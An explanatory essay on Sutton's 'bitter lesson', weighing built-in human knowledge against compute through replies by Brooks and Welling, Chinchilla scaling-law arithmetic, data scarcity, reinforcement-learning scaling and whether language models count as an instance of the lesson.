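Developers can filter training data with very little knowledge of any subject, for example by removing duplicate pages and garbled text. Rogers objects more specifically to selecting a language model's training data to raise its scores on benchmarks chosen in advance. Developers used to write hundreds of patterns by hand, and Rogers sees this selection as a substitute in which they sample hundreds of examples of each pattern. The comparison seems half right. Developers who train models on several selections and keep the best one are carrying out a search, which improves with more compute. But people chose the benchmarks, and a selection that works for school mathematics may need redoing for contract law. Whether the text itself counts as human knowledge is a larger question.

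The software wrapped around a language model, often called scaffolding, passes the model's requests to tools, selects what goes into its next input and saves notes for later. Some of this is general, since the ability to read files, run programs and search old notes would help with expenses, chess or chemistry. But a script that makes the model find the date, look up the payee and then choose among forty categories encodes the bookkeeper's procedure, so it is built-in knowledge just as much as her rules would be.

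*The Bitter Problem* reports that Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, advises people to skip scaffolding and bet on the next model. His advice is more convincing for scripts than for general tools, since even a better model can't open a file it has no connection to. The advice also assumes that the next model will arrive before the work is due. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* argues that adding compute is often neither practical nor the best choice. Scripts are at least easy to remove. The firm can delete one, run last month's expenses through the new model and compare the results. Sutton's worry about people getting locked in should matter less here, unless a developer has trained the model to work inside one wrapper.

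Built-in knowledge is easiest to identify in cases like Go, where people can state the whole task without hinting at the solution. Elsewhere, whether an assumption counts as built-in knowledge is a matter of degree. It depends on how many domains the assumption suits, how much new human work each domain requires, and how easily training or a programmer can undo it. On this view, Sutton's claim can still be tested, but only by comparing systems that have more built in with systems that have less.

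### Brooks and the ingenuity that moved

Brooks thinks that such comparisons leave out most of the human work. He calls it pedantic to make a network learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and expects this to increase the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. In the layers counted above, the fully connected version needs about 114 times as many multiplications per picture, not counting the extra examples it would need.

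One of Brooks's examples is colour constancy, people's ability to recognise a surface as the same colour in different light. He describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He says people don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or people could label enough pictures for a network to learn the correction. Brooks considers the labels just as much built-in knowledge as the extra stage, and calls replacing the stage with labelled pictures "sleight of hand". He also counts the design of networks, training procedures and specialised chips as built-in knowledge, and wants researchers to compare total costs, including energy.

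Sutton could accept nearly all of this. Designing a good learning method takes ingenuity, but he objects to building in knowledge of a particular domain. A stage that corrects for lighting helps only systems with cameras, whereas researchers have used the transformer for text, pictures and proteins. Labels are harder to defend, because each new domain needs its own. Still, a label gives the right answer without prescribing how to reach it, so a larger network can often learn more from the same labels. Brooks is right that engineers with a budget should judge a solution by its total cost, though the cheapest solution will change as compute gets cheaper.

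Brooks also predicted that specialised chips would tie hardware to particular networks, so that every new machine-learning problem would need new hardware. That has mostly not happened, because many fields adopted similar networks and could use the same chips. But how well each network design suited the available chips may have affected which designs became prominent. *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, an essay on molecular modelling, discusses this effect, called the "hardware lottery", in the competition between transformers and graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points such as atoms. If transformers succeeded partly because they suited the chips, their success is weaker evidence that general designs are better in themselves.

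### Welling and the missing simulator

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also replied to Sutton in 2019. He argued that built-in models matter where data are scarce and no simulator exists. AlphaZero could turn compute into data because the rules of Go gave it a perfect simulator. A hospital with 200 patients who have a rare disease cannot use more compute to get data on more patients. *The Relativity of Induction* explains that a learner needs much less data if it starts with an assumption that fits the way the data arise. The hospital's best option may therefore be to build in what its doctors know.

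This seems to be the most important qualification to the lesson, because it concerns a shortage that cheaper compute doesn't necessarily relieve. *G-Sim* (2025), which proposes simulators that combine language models with measured data, similarly argues that models learned purely from data need large, representative datasets that are often unavailable, and that they tend to fail in conditions unlike those in training. Such models are also poorly suited to predicting the effects of changing a system's structure, such as adding a ward to the hospital. *G-Sim* is promoting an alternative, but these difficulties are familiar.

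Sutton has since given what amounts to an answer in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system must keep updating its approximations from its own experience. Sutton agrees with Welling that an adequate simulator is missing but draws the opposite conclusion. His answer works best for a system that can act often and see the results quickly. It is much less useful to the hospital, or to anyone predicting a climate that has not yet occurred.

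Experiments can supply some of the missing data. In an interview with the podcast Latent Space, Welling describes them as a form of computation in which nature is the processor. But laboratory experiments don't necessarily get cheaper when chips do.

Recent weather forecasting supports both Sutton and Brooks. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a learned model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025, and the learned model is more accurate on many measures. Its designers left the equations of the atmosphere out of the network, as Sutton would. But they trained it largely on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and it starts each forecast from conditions estimated by the physics-based system. Knowledge of physics therefore still entered through the data, much as Brooks would have predicted.

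Protein models have followed a similar course. The part of AlphaFold 2 that positions atoms was designed to be equivariant, meaning that if the input frame turns, the predicted structure turns with it. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, dropped this constraint and learned from randomly rotated examples instead. Apple's SimpleFold (2025) used mostly standard transformer layers, but it trained on millions of structures predicted by earlier models, including AlphaFold 2. Its success shows that a folding model can do without much of the specialised design, but not that the field could have skipped that design, because the earlier models produced most of the training data.

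Exact physical laws remain the best candidates for built-in knowledge. A commenter on Brooks's post suggests encoding knowledge that constrains incorrect solutions but not correct ones. In principle, a true symmetry does this. Web Directions' *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials*, a summary of an interview with Welling, notes that an inductive bias can reduce the need for data but can make training harder if the bias is not perfectly correct.

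Researchers who predict the forces between atoms have not settled whether to build in even the symmetries they know to be exact. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) still asks whether they should build more physics into their networks, enlarge the networks, or spend the money on more or better data. The best choice depends on how quickly errors fall as they do more of each.

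## What scaling laws say about compute and data

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that describe how quickly a language model's error falls as researchers add weights, data and compute. A laboratory can train many small models, fit a curve to their results, and use it to plan a model that needs thousands of times as much compute. Sutton advised researchers to prefer methods that keep improving with compute, and scaling laws let engineers estimate the size of that improvement. The same curves give less encouraging estimates of how far compute can substitute for data.

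The usual measure of error is the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. If the probability were always one in ten, the loss would be 2.30.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion weights on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When neither data nor compute limited a model, doubling its weights cut the loss by about 5%. Loss followed similar power laws for data and compute, and some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Design details mattered much less. For example, varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. That result fits Sutton's argument, but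 it comes mostly from comparing transformers with one another, so it largely leaves open how much the choice of a transformer matters.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this approach. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

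In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that the number of weights and the number of training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attribute their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower it on a schedule that ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for every model, so a loss measured partway through was worse than the final loss of a run planned to stop at that point. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

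To test the new recommendation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a newer version of gradient descent, and DeepMind had only this one pair of runs at that scale. Still, Chinchilla did clearly better with a quarter as many weights. Reading the bitter lesson as "more compute wins" doesn't explain this result, because both models used the same amount of compute.

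### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results as

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where:

- *L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss that comes from having a network of limited size.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss that comes from training on limited data.
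- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the two extra losses shrink. The published values are 0.34 and 0.28.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Total compute is therefore *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who wants more weights has to train on fewer tokens.

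Suppose the developer adds 1% more weights and removes 1% of the tokens. The loss from limited size falls by about α per cent of itself, while the loss from limited data rises by about β per cent of itself. If the fall is larger than the rise, the change is worth making. At the best split, the two cancel:

α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same condition with calculus and shows that the best number of tokens per weight is proportional to *C*^((α−β)/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, this ratio is the same at every budget, and the best amount of data grows as the square root of compute.

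The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the coloured points in a graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too heavily, and their fitting software had stopped too early. Their constants implied training on about 70 tokens per weight, although they had trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit gives α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658 and a ratio of about 20, which agrees with the team's other two methods.

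With the refitted constants, the formula explains Gopher's defeat:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The totals include *E*, which is 1.82. Gopher had the smaller loss from limited size but a much larger loss from limited data.

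### How far weights can replace data

Now suppose that data is scarce but compute is free. A developer who starts with a compute-optimal model could keep adding weights until the loss from limited size vanished, then cut the data until the total loss was back where it started. The reduced amount of data, *D*′, satisfies

*B*/*D*′^β = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The compute-optimal condition says that *A*/*N*^α equals β/α times *B*/*D*^β. Substituting this gives

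*D*/*D*′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published exponents, even infinitely many weights would cut the data needed for the same loss by a factor of only about 8.5. The exponents of Besiroglu and colleagues give 7.1, as do those in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a separate fit to web text. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the figure at about ten, which is slightly high but leads to the same conclusion.

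Most of the saving is also very expensive. On the refitted constants, matching the loss of a compute-optimal model with less data would require:

| Share of the original data | Size of model | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| One quarter | 17 times | 4.3 times |
| One sixth | 450 times | 75 times |
| Less than 1/7.1 | Impossible | Impossible |

Patel compares his factor of ten with the far larger gap between the data that models and people learn from, and concludes that people must be on a different curve. But he assumes a compute-optimal starting point, which many current models don't have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, sometimes as many as 2,000, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion weights and 16 trillion tokens,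 by the refitted formula, unlimited weights would cut the data needed by a factor of about 175. Much of such a model's training data makes up for its small size. This factor is much larger than ten, though still well short of the thousands to millions that Patel has in mind.

These limits also depend on extending the formula far beyond the models used to fit it, the largest of which had about 16 billion weights. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs grows. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which size and data interact, as in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. In one of its main tests, the new law cuts the error by roughly half or more when predicting the effect of larger models or more data separately, but hardly reduces it when both are far beyond the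 fitted range. Limits of seven or eight are therefore rough estimates for one way of training.

### Running out of text

The formula leaves out three things that could get more out of a fixed supply of text. It treats the training algorithm as fixed, though a better one would change the constants. It assumes that nearly every token is new, so it doesn't cover repeated data. It also has no separate term for synthetic data, meaning text that models generate for training.

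These omissions matter more as developers run short of human text. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, after allowing for quality and repetition, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. Patel puts the training sets of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the largest may already be close to that total. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion weights would need 216 trillion tokens.

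*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. Under Chinchilla's rule, training data should double when compute quadruples, so the amount needed would double every year, much faster than the supply of web text grows.

According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as using new text, but that further passes soon brought little benefit. Kim and colleagues asked what more a developer with unlimited compute could do. They limited the data to 200 million tokens and first tried ordinary training. Too many passes made the models memorise the text, and their loss on new text rose. Adding weights also eventually hurt performance, as a model with 1.4 billion weights did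 worse than one with 600 million. Ordinary training therefore can't reach the limit that the formula gives for infinitely many weights.

Two simple changes helped a lot. Kim and colleagues first made weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, up to 30 times stronger than usual. The loss then fell steadily as models grew. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling.

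| Method | Estimated best loss | Data ordinary training would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with size and passes tuned | 3.75 | 1 times |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited weights | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited weights and unlimited models in the ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, improved results as much as 3.75 times the data would. By the usual estimate of 6*ND*, training it took roughly ten thousand times the compute of the small model that Chinchilla's ratio would prescribe for 200 million tokens. Running five large models also takes a lot of compute, but this is easier to avoid. A single model with 300 million weights, trained on the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models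 of that size, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

They also found that synthetic data can help even without a stronger model to generate it. A model trained on a mix of real text and text from another model of the same size and design outperformed the model that generated the text. The data savings also carried over to a more practical task. An ensemble of eight models given further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

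The later *q0* (2026) goes further, reporting a 12.9-fold saving in data on the Slowrun benchmark, which allows 100 million tokens and almost unlimited compute. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) warns that the best settings can require too many sequential training steps to finish by any realistic deadline. Each step depends on the one before, so extra processors can't run them all at once. The paper's largest dataset had 3 billion tokens, thousands of times fewer than leading models use. Kim and colleagues predict that their savings would persist with more data, but nobody seems to have published a test near full scale.

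This research supports Sutton in one respect, because weight decay and ensembling contain no knowledge of language and let developers use extra compute to get better results from the same text. They also weaken Welling's objection that compute can't make up for missing data. But getting by with five or ten times less data wouldn't help much at a hospital that has data on only 200 patients.

### Amodei's seven factors

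Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a co-author of the 2020 scaling laws, had written down a broader hypothesis in 2017. He told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview from early 2026, that he still holds it. He called it the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It says that clever techniques don't matter very much, and that only a few things do:

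1. the amount of raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data and the breadth of what it covers;
4. how long training lasts;
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal.

The sixth and seventh concern normalisation and conditioning, techniques that keep the calculation numerically stable as it grows.

Amodei says that Sutton's essay, published about two years later, makes basically the same claim. They agree that researchers overrate methods designed for particular problems. Amodei's examples from 2017 include people who treated reasoning as a separate problem from language modelling, and Sutton would probably have expected their approach to lose to more general methods. Both also think that reinforcement learning scales.

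Sutton ranks methods by how well they use compute, and predicts which will win as compute gets cheaper. Amodei lists seven ingredients that he thinks are enough. Two of them are about data, which doesn't get cheaper at the same rate, and somebody has to decide what counts as good or broad data. Amodei considers breadth very important. By his account, OpenAI's first GPT model trained on a narrow range of literary text and generalised poorly to other kinds. Generalisation came, he says, only with GPT-2, which trained on a wide sample of web pages.

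Either claim could be true without the other. Both men will have been right if systems that learn mainly from human text reach Amodei's goals and are later surpassed by systems that learn from their own experience. If nothing ever surpasses them, Amodei will still have been right, but Sutton's own forecast for language models will have failed. Amodei's list is also hard to refute, because it includes most of what a developer can change apart from the design of the network, and so almost any success fits it. The clearest evidence against it would be a task that existing networks could not do despite ample compute and broad data, but that a new kind of network then could.

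### Scaling reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. Patel pointed out to Amodei that this kind of training has no publicly known scaling law like the one for pretraining. Amodei replied that other companies had published results on mathematics contests that were log-linear in training time, meaning each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of points. He said Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. He gave no figures, and as Anthropic's chief executive he has an interest in the answer.

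Toby Ord of the University of Oxford accepts that the gains look log-linear but thinks they will soon cost too much. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (late 2025), he examined charts that OpenAI had released for its reasoning models. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more compute when answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so it needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain.

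Ord then estimates what it would take to match the step from one GPT generation to the next:

- Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last.
- Two earlier studies suggest that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more compute when answering.
- Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as that, so 1,000 becomes 1,000,000.

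Ord estimates that the companies had already increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a million-fold by November 2025. This had at most doubled total training compute, because they had started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of training compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once it matches pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord calculates that another million-fold increase, starting from xAI's Grok 4, would use five years of the world's electricity. He therefore expected only one or two more improvements that would take little extra compute.

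Ord calls his figure an educated guess, and each step in it is open to doubt. The slope comes mainly from one company's results on one type of mathematics problem, and one of the two earlier studies used board games. The calculation also assumes that developers will keep getting the same return from each unit of compute. If better algorithms or training tasks made reinforcement learning ten times more efficient, developers would need five tenfold increases in compute instead of six. Ord's conclusion would therefore hold after modest improvements, though perhaps not after a large one.

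In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues published a more systematic study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, based on more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that as training compute increases, success rates follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling. Curves fitted to the early part of a run predicted the rest well, in one case up to 100,000 hours of processor time. Some details of the training method changed the ceiling, but many changed only how quickly a model approached it. Methods that did best with little compute could fall behind with more, which Khatri and colleagues relate to the bitter lesson.

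The middle of an S-shaped curve looks like a straight line on a chart of this kind, so Amodei's log-linear gains could still level off later. Ord assumes that OpenAI's lines are also part of a larger S-curve. But a ceiling on one set of problems doesn't have to limit a model's general ability, because a developer can switch to harder problems. Ord also worries about breadth, and guesses in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning will add fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining did, because each long attempt yields so little information.

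### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the period when scaling led the field is over. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. In the age of scaling, companies had a recipe that reliably gave better results when they added compute and data, so investing in it was low-risk. But data is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expects a return to trying many different ideas, this time with very large computers.

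Neither Sutskever nor Amodei is a neutral judge, because Sutskever's company is betting on research and Amodei's has bet heavily on scale. Amodei said a few months later that pretraining was still producing gains. Ord's account is closer to Sutskever's. He says that pretraining compute grew a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and that GPT-4.5 used ten times more than GPT-4 before OpenAI quietly withdrew it.

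AI progress shows no sign of a stall, and if the end of scaling meant slower progress, the slowdown should have appeared by now. The research organisation METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, though it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. That is about a fourfold increase in seven months, compared with a doubling in the same time under METR's older trend. These are mostly software tasks, and progress elsewhere may have been slower.

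Sutskever said that further progress would depend on new recipes, not that it would stall, and a rapid rise in METR's figures doesn't show whether it came from more compute or better ideas. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that steady trends in AI have always been the sum of many hard-won advances, several of which looked like breakthroughs to the people involved. If so, there was never a pure age of scaling, and the trend could continue through a change of recipe without a visible break. To decide between Sutskever and Amodei, we would need to know how much each new model gained from compute alone, which the companies don't publish.

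Sutton's lesson doesn't depend on whether pretraining is replaced. If a new method replaces it and uses compute better, he could count that method as support for the lesson, as he does both Deep Blue and AlphaZero.

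## Whether language models are an instance of the lesson

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is the kind of method Sutton recommends because it is general and keeps improving with compute. But the model learns from text that people wrote, so it also absorbs a vast amount of what people already know. Whether it counts as an instance of the bitter lesson depends on which of these facts matters more.

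Many researchers at the leading laboratories seem to think the scaling matters more. Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that they routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically from added computation, and that they assume language models qualify because of the scaling laws. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* calls every neural network an example of the lesson and credits scale with the whole advance from GPT-2 to GPT-6, but this leaves out the reinforcement learning developers added along the way.

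The opposing view is that training on human text is another way of building in human knowledge. Nobody programs a rule about railway companies into the model, but it learns the rule from what bookkeepers have written. If this view is right, systems that learn from experience should eventually outperform language models. Sutton uses "experience" to mean a system's own stream of actions, observations and rewards.

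Sutton partly agrees with both views. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models clearly use massive computation and will scale "up to the limits of the Internet", but that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. In his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. Calling them a negative example is a forecast that something less reliant on human knowledge will overtake them.

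Text is also an unusual kind of built-in knowledge. A collection of web pages covers nearly every subject, whereas Deep Blue's chess features were useless outside chess. Further training can change what a model learned from the pages.

### Sutton's case

Sutton made his case in the interview with Patel and, more cautiously, with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that systems will soon learn mainly from data they generate by acting. Such a system would learn over months or years and not in short conversations. It would act on the world directly, earn rewards from the results, and reason in ways that need not copy human thought. Together, the two sources give four premises:

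1. Imitation gives a system no goal, and therefore no ground truth about what it should do.
2. A model of what people say is not a model of what happens.
3. Human data will run out.
4. Starting from human knowledge and adding more scalable methods later has always turned out badly.

### Goals and ground truth

Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that a language model's goal was next-token prediction, Sutton replied that this doesn't count as a goal, because predicting the tokens doesn't influence them. He argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and he therefore rejects the idea that pretraining supplies prior knowledge, which he says has to be a first guess at some truth that the system can later check.

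For example, a model that learns to fill in an expenses sheet by imitating a bookkeeper learns that she files client dinners under travel, but not whether the tax office accepted this. If she was wrong, a better imitation will repeat her mistake more reliably.

This is a fair description of pretraining, but developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Patel pointed out that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so it presumably had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is different because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. This leaves a much narrower objection, that the method may not work where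 no program can check the answer.

Silver and Sutton are optimistic about finding rewards outside mathematics. They object to rewards that depend on an expert's opinion of an action before anyone sees its effects, such as a cookery expert's verdict on a cake recipe, because a system trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They call a reward grounded if it measures a consequence. Examples include a report from someone who has eaten the cake, exam results, profit and energy consumption.

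Silver and Sutton also sketch how a user could steer a system that learns from such measurements. A neural network would compute a reward from the user's request and the available data. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system would then adjust the combination according to the user's later satisfaction. They admit that this would not guarantee perfect alignment. A more awkward problem for Sutton's argument is that the network would need information about what people mean by fitness, and the obvious source is human text.

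Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are not different in kind, and describes next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The mathematics largely supports him. Suppose the model gives probability *p* to the token the human writer used. If the model guessed a token and earned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, its expected reward would be *p*. Pretraining raises ln *p* instead. For a single token, both move the weights in the same direction, but the gradient of ln *p* is 1/*p* times as large. If *p* is one in a thousand, imitation therefore adjusts the weights a thousand times as much as guessing would on average, because the text reveals the answer.

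This explains why imitation is so efficient at the start, but it doesn't refute Sutton, since the reward still measures only agreement with what somebody wrote. Patel accepts this but thinks the more important question is whether imitation helps a system learn from ground truth afterwards.

### Models of people and models of the world

Patel claimed that language models contain the best world models yet built. Sutton says that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Both are partly right, because much text records what happened, and predicting that text can require some model of the events.

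In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to predict the next move in lists of legal moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Only about 0.01% of its predictions were illegal. The researchers could also work out the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predictions changed to match.

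Othello is a tiny world, though, and a list of moves determines the position. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a similar network on taxi journeys in New York. It gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. Closing 1% of the streets cut its accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. A network can therefore predict a record very well even if its model of the world fails as soon as something changes. Sutton's premise understates what imitation can produce, but he is right that predicting text well doesn't guarantee a sound model of events.

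Agents (systems that act through tools) do receive evidence about what happens when they act. If a model runs a program, it receives the output, and a developer could train the model to predict that output. Patel has heard from researchers that the simplest way of training a model on everything it observes doesn't work well. Those poor results so far don't prove that a language model can't learn this way.

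### The supply of human data

The third premise is the least controversial, since pretraining already uses much of the available human text. Silver and Sutton claim that most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong system has been used or soon will be. They add that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they offer no measurements.

They also argue that human data limits what a system can discover. A system trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. Getting beyond each theory required experiments. But the people who replaced Newton's mechanics had studied it first. In the Sequoia interview, Khurram Javed, now Sutton's business partner, says such breakthroughs happen when someone accumulates existing knowledge and then builds new abstractions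 from experience. The example shows that a system needs contact with the world, but not that it should do without human text.

Starting from text also doesn't seem to limit what a system can learn later. The Algorithmic Bridge says that GPT-6 can handle Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous questions in mathematics. If so, a system that began with human writing has gone beyond anything in that writing, though it learned through reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

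Developers could also generate more data, but Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. Javed objects that people have to decide which synthetic data is good, and asks who would produce it if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on holiday. For a drone that navigates by echolocation, he says, somebody would first have to understand the problem well enough to simulate it. The interviewer replies that newer self-driving car companies train largely in simulation and then adjust their systems for real roads. Javed answers that large teams of engineers had to build and repeatedly correct those simulators. He does not object to simulators that a system learns for itself and can correct from experience.

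### Starting from human knowledge

Patel's main reply concerns the fourth premise. He borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel. Fossil fuels will run out, but nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. In the same way, human text might be necessary to reach systems that no longer need it. Patel expects someone to eventually find a method that starts from nothing and outperforms everything trained on human data, but he doesn't think it has to come first.

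Reinforcement learning only works if the system sometimes succeeds, because otherwise it gets no reward. Suppose that only one ten-token formula balances a firm's accounts. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce it about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. If pretraining raises the chance to one in a hundred, the model has a 63% chance of producing the formula within a hundred attempts, and reinforcement learning can then make the formula more likely.

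In Go, one side wins even when two copies of a program play at random, so AlphaZero got a useful reward from its first game. A language model that answered difficult mathematics problems at random would almost never be right, so it would have almost no reward to learn from. This is one reason AlphaZero's success without human games doesn't show that a language model could do without human text.

Sutton's claim that human starting points have always turned out badly is also too strong. In his favour, AlphaZero learned without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, which started from them. But AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, began by imitating human games, and versions trained without human data did far worse. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 learned without human games and beat the world champions in the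 same year, although its designers chose intermediate rewards by hand. These cases suggest that how much a human starting point helps depends on the task and the training method.

By 2026, Sutton sounded less opposed to starting from human knowledge. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", though they have been enemies in practice. Javed said that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that the big disagreement is about models that stop learning afterwards. Javed still thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch, because the algorithms he and Sutton propose learn how to learn during the original training. If he is right, today's models would be a poor foundation for technical reasons. Nobody has yet shown this at the scale of a leading language model.

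### Karpathy's ghosts

Karpathy agrees with Sutton that language models are not a pure case of the lesson. People wrote the pretraining text, selected the examples for imitation and adjusted the mix of tasks for reinforcement learning. No one has a single algorithm that can be switched on and left to learn everything from experience. But Karpathy doubts that the usual evidence, which comes from Go, shows such an algorithm is possible. He calls Go a harder version of noughts and crosses, too simple and closed to stand for the real world.

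Karpathy's other doubt concerns animals, which Sutton often cites as proof that learning from experience works. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It could not do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learner with random weights would. Evolution has already provided much of this ability. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process that nobody can feasibly repeat.

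He concludes that developers are building "ghosts", imperfect imitations of people distilled from their documents, rather than animals. In a later interview quoted by Willison, he said these ghosts start from a different point in the space of possible intelligences but could become somewhat more like animals over time. They might also remain permanently different from animals, as aeroplanes are from birds, and still be extremely useful.

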